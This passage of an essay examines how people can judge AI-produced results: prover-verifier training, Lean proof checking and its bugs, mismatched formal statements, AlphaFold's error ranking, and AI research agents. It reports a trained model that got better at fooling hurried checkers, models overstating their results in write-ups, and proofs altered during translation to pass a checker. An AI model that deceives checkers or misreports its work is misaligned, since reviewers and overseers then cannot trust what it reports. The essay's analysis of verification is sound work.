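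The helpful solutions became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their judgments. But these people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model better at deceiving people.

The helpful model's solutions were easier to follow, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to reach correct answers. When people with limited time checked solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness alone, they made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained one. The more accurate model is better if nobody will check its work, but a slightly less accurate model with solutions that are easier to follow may be safer if somebody will.

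The verifier had to learn from problems with known answers, so the method can help with unanswered questions only if a model trained on easier problems still writes checkable solutions to harder ones.

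## How are new mathematical and scientific results from AI judged?

A model can be trained to check school mathematics on problems with known answers, but open research problems have no answer key. Mathematicians and scientists now receive many AI answers to such problems. How well they can judge an answer depends largely on whether they can check it without trusting the system that produced it. They can confirm some answers in minutes. For others, the only test is an expert's opinion, and a correct but unexpected result is most at risk of rejection in these cases.

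### Recovering the seeds of a cryptographic standard

The factors of 8,051 are harder to find than to check. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude solved a much harder problem whose answer is also easier to check than to find. The problem involved elliptic curves, a type of equation that security software uses to produce digital signatures.

The US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000. Each came with a seed, a 20-byte string that anyone can put through a fixed scrambling procedure to get one of the numbers that define the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, so some people suspected that the NSA had tried a great many seeds until one led to a curve with a secret weakness. The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime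 NSA employee, who remembered scrambling a joke sentence saying that he and a colleague deserved a raise.

According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), somebody had generated the seeds by starting an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and taking 20 bytes at a time until a string gave a valid curve. Valsorda, who had announced a reward for the solution three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program to check. If it starts from the clock reading for 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of the curve P-256. Six clock readings from 1997 and 1998 reproduce ten published seeds.

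This cannot be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if someone tried 10,000 strings for every second, the chance of hitting one particular seed by luck would be about

$$\frac{6.3 \times 10^7 \times 10^4}{2^{160}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-37},$$

where $2^{160}$ is the number of possible seeds. Valsorda therefore had no need to know how Claude found the answer, and his check would have been just as good if someone had guessed it.

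An expert who trusted Solinas's memory might well have rejected the clock explanation at first, but running the program would have corrected that mistake.

The check leaves some things unexplained. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the gaps. The conclusion that the curves have no planted weakness also takes a further argument. One known technique for planting a weakness needed the freedom to choose among about $2^{70}$ seeds. Someone who could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had only

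$$6.3 \times 10^7 \times 16 \approx 2^{30}$$

choices. If the technique really needed all $2^{70}$, it would have had about one chance in a trillion of working.

### What a proof checker checks

Few mathematical results can be checked this quickly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales used long computer calculations to prove Kepler's conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges (about 74%). After several years the referees said they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it.

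The computer-assisted proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture were both right. Georges Gonthier completed a version of the first in 2005 that a computer could check line by line, and a team led by Thomas Hales did the same for the second in 2014. The doubters' caution was still reasonable at the time.

Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura, is now the usual tool for this kind of check. A user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an opaque network wrote the proof. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic, far more than any referee could read.

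The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions. This gap let a user prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. A separately written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof, because the week-old version used had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

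Lean now comes with four extra kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several programs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that con-leche has a proof of consistency, which means that nothing it accepts can lead to a contradiction unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, does too. The official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, and the software that runs con-leche could still contain faults. Even so, it now seems very unlikely that all the kernels would accept a false proof.

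Mathematicians learn much less when Lean's kernel rejects a proof than when it accepts one. A rejection means only that the proof, as written, has a gap or an error. The theorem may still be true, and so may a theorem that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement written in code. Someone still has to confirm that the code expresses the intended theorem, and Lean's manual lists this among the things a user has to believe for the kernel's check to be meaningful.

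Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting $a = b = c = 0$ gives $0 + 0 = 0$ and makes the statement false. This slip is fairly harmless because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be worse. If the code accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof that did not establish the intended theorem.

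Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for checking proofs from strangers. As the Lean manual describes, the recipient first writes the statement to be proved, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents a proof of a different statement from being accepted, but comparator cannot detect whether the recipient wrote the wrong statement.

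On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, many of them accompanied by Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the headline theorem was the conjecture itself, but a reader who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

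Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. Ignoring every paper that lacks a Lean proof would probably mean rejecting many correct results along with the faulty ones.

Reading the statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. The mathematician behind the Xena blog had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is some evidence, since a badly defined group would probably leave the list incomplete and make the theorem false. But it is weaker evidence than having someone read the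 definitions, because some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that a mathematical object with all the required properties exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In October 2026 OpenAI's models produced a Lean proof that such an object exists for the "pure" version, which leaves out matter such as quarks. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

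David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the five-member Yang–Mills group. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem for the million-dollar Millennium Prize. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. They therefore compared the definitions and statements in the code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

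The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory the models had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. For example, if a theorem required only that some quantum theory obeying the general rules exist, a theory in which particles never affect one another could satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

If the committee had stopped at the first theorem and turned the work down, it would have made a false rejection, because the construction was what OpenAI had said it was. A committee that accepted the first theorem without reading it closely would have been right by luck. Lean gave no warning of either mistake. (The prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a smallest possible particle mass above zero, which this result does not supply.)

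Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. They drew criticism for keeping the proof to themselves while they checked it. They still think a short delay is worthwhile, because readers then receive a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and released the rest of OpenAI's material marked as unassessed. A delay makes people less likely to believe a wrong result, but it leaves five people to find every mistake on their own.

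### Is a correct proof enough?

Most AI results in mathematics also come with a proof in ordinary prose, and a Lean check does not always establish that this version is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) discuss OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A model can change an argument while translating it into Lean, because the translation counts as successful once the kernel accepts it.

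This is no reason to doubt the theorem that Lean checked, but it is a reason for care with the written proof. Someone who studies that proof to learn why solutions blow up may be studying an argument that nobody has verified. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers cannot solve. This is a worst-case result, so careful people may still be able to translate a particular proof faithfully.

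Other mathematicians object even to proofs that are correct in both versions. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. They see a solution as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Ken Thompson's chess database also gives solutions without much understanding, since for many positions the only explanation is a huge tree of moves.

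DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a related complaint about OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it. That process depends on human attention, which is scarce. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours on each result. A referee who needed two weeks for each paper would take about 30 years to review them all.

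In his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as an appeal to authority. He does not claim to know that the results are true until he has studied them himself.

The comparison with authority is fair up to a point. Most people who rely on a Lean check have neither run it nor read the statement. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, which is not true of an expert's opinion. (For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind the Xena blog ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 500 gigabytes.)

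Checking can also help people understand a proof. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to slides by Lean (2026), the team checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument. But people did the formalising here, and they presumably learned much more from it than they would have from a finished file.

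These objections concern what mathematicians should do with the checked theorems, and none is a reason to think the theorems are false. But an overload of results can have much the same effect as wrongly rejecting correct papers, because a correct paper that nobody has time to read contributes little more to mathematics than a rejected one.

### Can an opaque model suggest what other methods prove?

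No proof-checking kernel can confirm a claim about proteins or earthquakes. Even so, the philosopher Eamon Duede, whose argument Rathkopf discusses, thinks opacity is often harmless in science. Duede separates discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, from justification, in which they establish whether it is true. If an opaque model suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test that hypothesis by ordinary methods, the evidence comes from the tests, so it doesn't matter that nobody can say how the model arrived at the suggestion.

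A 2021 result about knots by Alex Davies and colleagues fits this description well. Mathematicians measure knots in two ways that seemed to have little to do with each other, one geometric and one algebraic. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature $\sigma$, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, which suggested that a connection existed. The researchers then calculated which inputs had influenced the network most and found three. From these, mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess failed on knots constructed to break it. They revised it and proved that, for some constant $c$ and every knot $K$ of a large class,

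$$|\,2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)\,| < c \cdot \frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^{3}},$$

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot and inj measures how narrow that space becomes. The proof does not depend on the network at all. If the network had been picking up an artefact, the mathematicians would have wasted some time, but they would not have ended up believing a false theorem.

Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are rarely so separate. Scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly by how reliable they think the source is. Before anyone had tested the protein-prediction system AlphaFold on a large scale, its developers had given reasons to expect good predictions. People invested in it partly for those reasons, not merely because it produced interesting guesses.

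I think the dispute turns largely on how many outputs anyone can test.

The knot researchers had one hypothesis and could prove it. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories have determined only a few hundred thousand by experiment. Biologists therefore use most predictions without testing them individually. Duede's separation does not help in those cases, because the prediction itself has to be trustworthy. Scientists can also miss a correct suggestion if they never choose it for testing.

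### How AlphaFold's developers manage its errors

AlphaFold 3 is Rathkopf's main example of why scientists should judge the whole workflow around a model and not the model alone.

Most stretches of a protein fold into one stable shape, but others are disordered, meaning they stay loose and keep changing shape with their surroundings. AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model, sometimes predicts a compact shape for a disordered stretch that has no such shape. Its developers address this at three points.

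AlphaFold 3's developers added predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to its training data because the earlier model draws disordered stretches of protein as long open loops. This greatly reduced the number of invented shapes in AlphaFold 3's predictions but did not eliminate them.

Next, AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures and ranks them. Part of the network, the confidence head, has learned to estimate how far a candidate is likely to differ from a structure measured in the laboratory. Because it trained on a different task, it can detect errors that the generating part keeps making. The developers combined its estimates with two rules from chemistry:

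$$\text{score} = 0.8\,\text{ipTM} + 0.2\,\text{pTM} + 0.5\,d - 100\,k.$$

Here pTM is the estimated accuracy of the whole structure, and ipTM is the estimated accuracy of the places where molecules meet. The number $d$ is the share of the structure that looks loose and exposed, and $k$ is 1 if too many atoms overlap, which is physically impossible, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one candidate folds a doubtful stretch tightly and another leaves it loose:

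| | ipTM | pTM | $d$ | $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Loose | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.79 |

The confidence head slightly prefers the tight candidate, but the bonus for looseness reverses the order, and the user receives the loose one.

Finally, the confidence head gives each atom's neighbourhood a score, the pLDDT, so that a biologist can rely on one part of a structure and be wary of another. The developers tested both kinds of score on separate data. The top-ranked candidate became more accurate as AlphaFold 3 generated more candidates, and low pLDDT scores identified disordered stretches.

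The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects to this general approach. He argues that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, and that nobody can trace a neural network's errors to a step in its computation. Rathkopf answers that a workflow needs only enough information about when errors occur. That seems right for AlphaFold. Its developers could not say which weights produced a false fold, but they knew that such folds appear in disordered stretches and look too compact. Sorting errors by kind, which is one part of error analysis, was enough to catch many of them without tracing them to their causes, which is the other part.

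The ranking can also place a correct structure below a wrong one. Some disordered stretches fold when they attach to another molecule, and if the stretch in the table were one of these, the bonus would have put the correct, tight candidate second. The developers' tests show that the ranking helps on average for proteins whose structures are known, but they are weak evidence about a protein that breaks the usual pattern. The ranking is still less likely to reject novel structures than a filter that discards whatever lies far from the training data, because it penalises conflict with chemistry rather than unfamiliarity alone.

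The local scores carry less of this risk, because a biologist who sees a surprising fold with a low score can still decide to test it in the laboratory. But the biologist may never see a fold that is ranked second.

### Research that has no independent check

Much research ends in a judgment, for example that an experiment answers the question or that an idea is worth pursuing. When AI writes research of this kind, reviewers can't check it with a proof-checking kernel or compare it with a measured structure.

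Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The original researchers' verdicts deserve serious weight because they knew the questions better than anyone else. But because they had done the research themselves, a valid answer that took a different route could have looked to them like a failure. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people and hide who wrote each one. Reviewers could still misjudge both kinds of paper, but they would not be harder on one because of its source.

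Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) used a task with a numerical score. Two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

A mistaken rejection is less likely here, because other researchers can repeat the training runs and measure the gain. But a reviewer who finds that the write-up exaggerates may still reject the whole paper, even though a method with 15% of the gain is a real, if modest, improvement. It is safer to ignore the description and judge the measurements.

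According to an argument from May 2026, the errors left in AI-produced research will increasingly be the ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a system's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. The developers retrain the system on the reviewers' complaints until only 5 of those 80 remain. The 20 errors that reviewers missed also remain, because nobody complained about them. The number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 94%, but the total has fallen by only 75%, and reviewers miss 20 of the 25 that are left.

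If reviewers reliably marked down a certain kind of surprising but true finding, the same training would also teach the system to stop producing it, and the reviewers would never discover their mistake.

People can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in papers and counting how many the reviewers catch. But they can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the system they are reviewing. Repeating an experiment from the beginning is a better test, because a second team can get a different result without knowing what the first did wrong. However, it costs about as much as the original research and cannot settle whether an idea is important. Researchers may have to wait to judge that until they see whether anyone finds a use for the idea.
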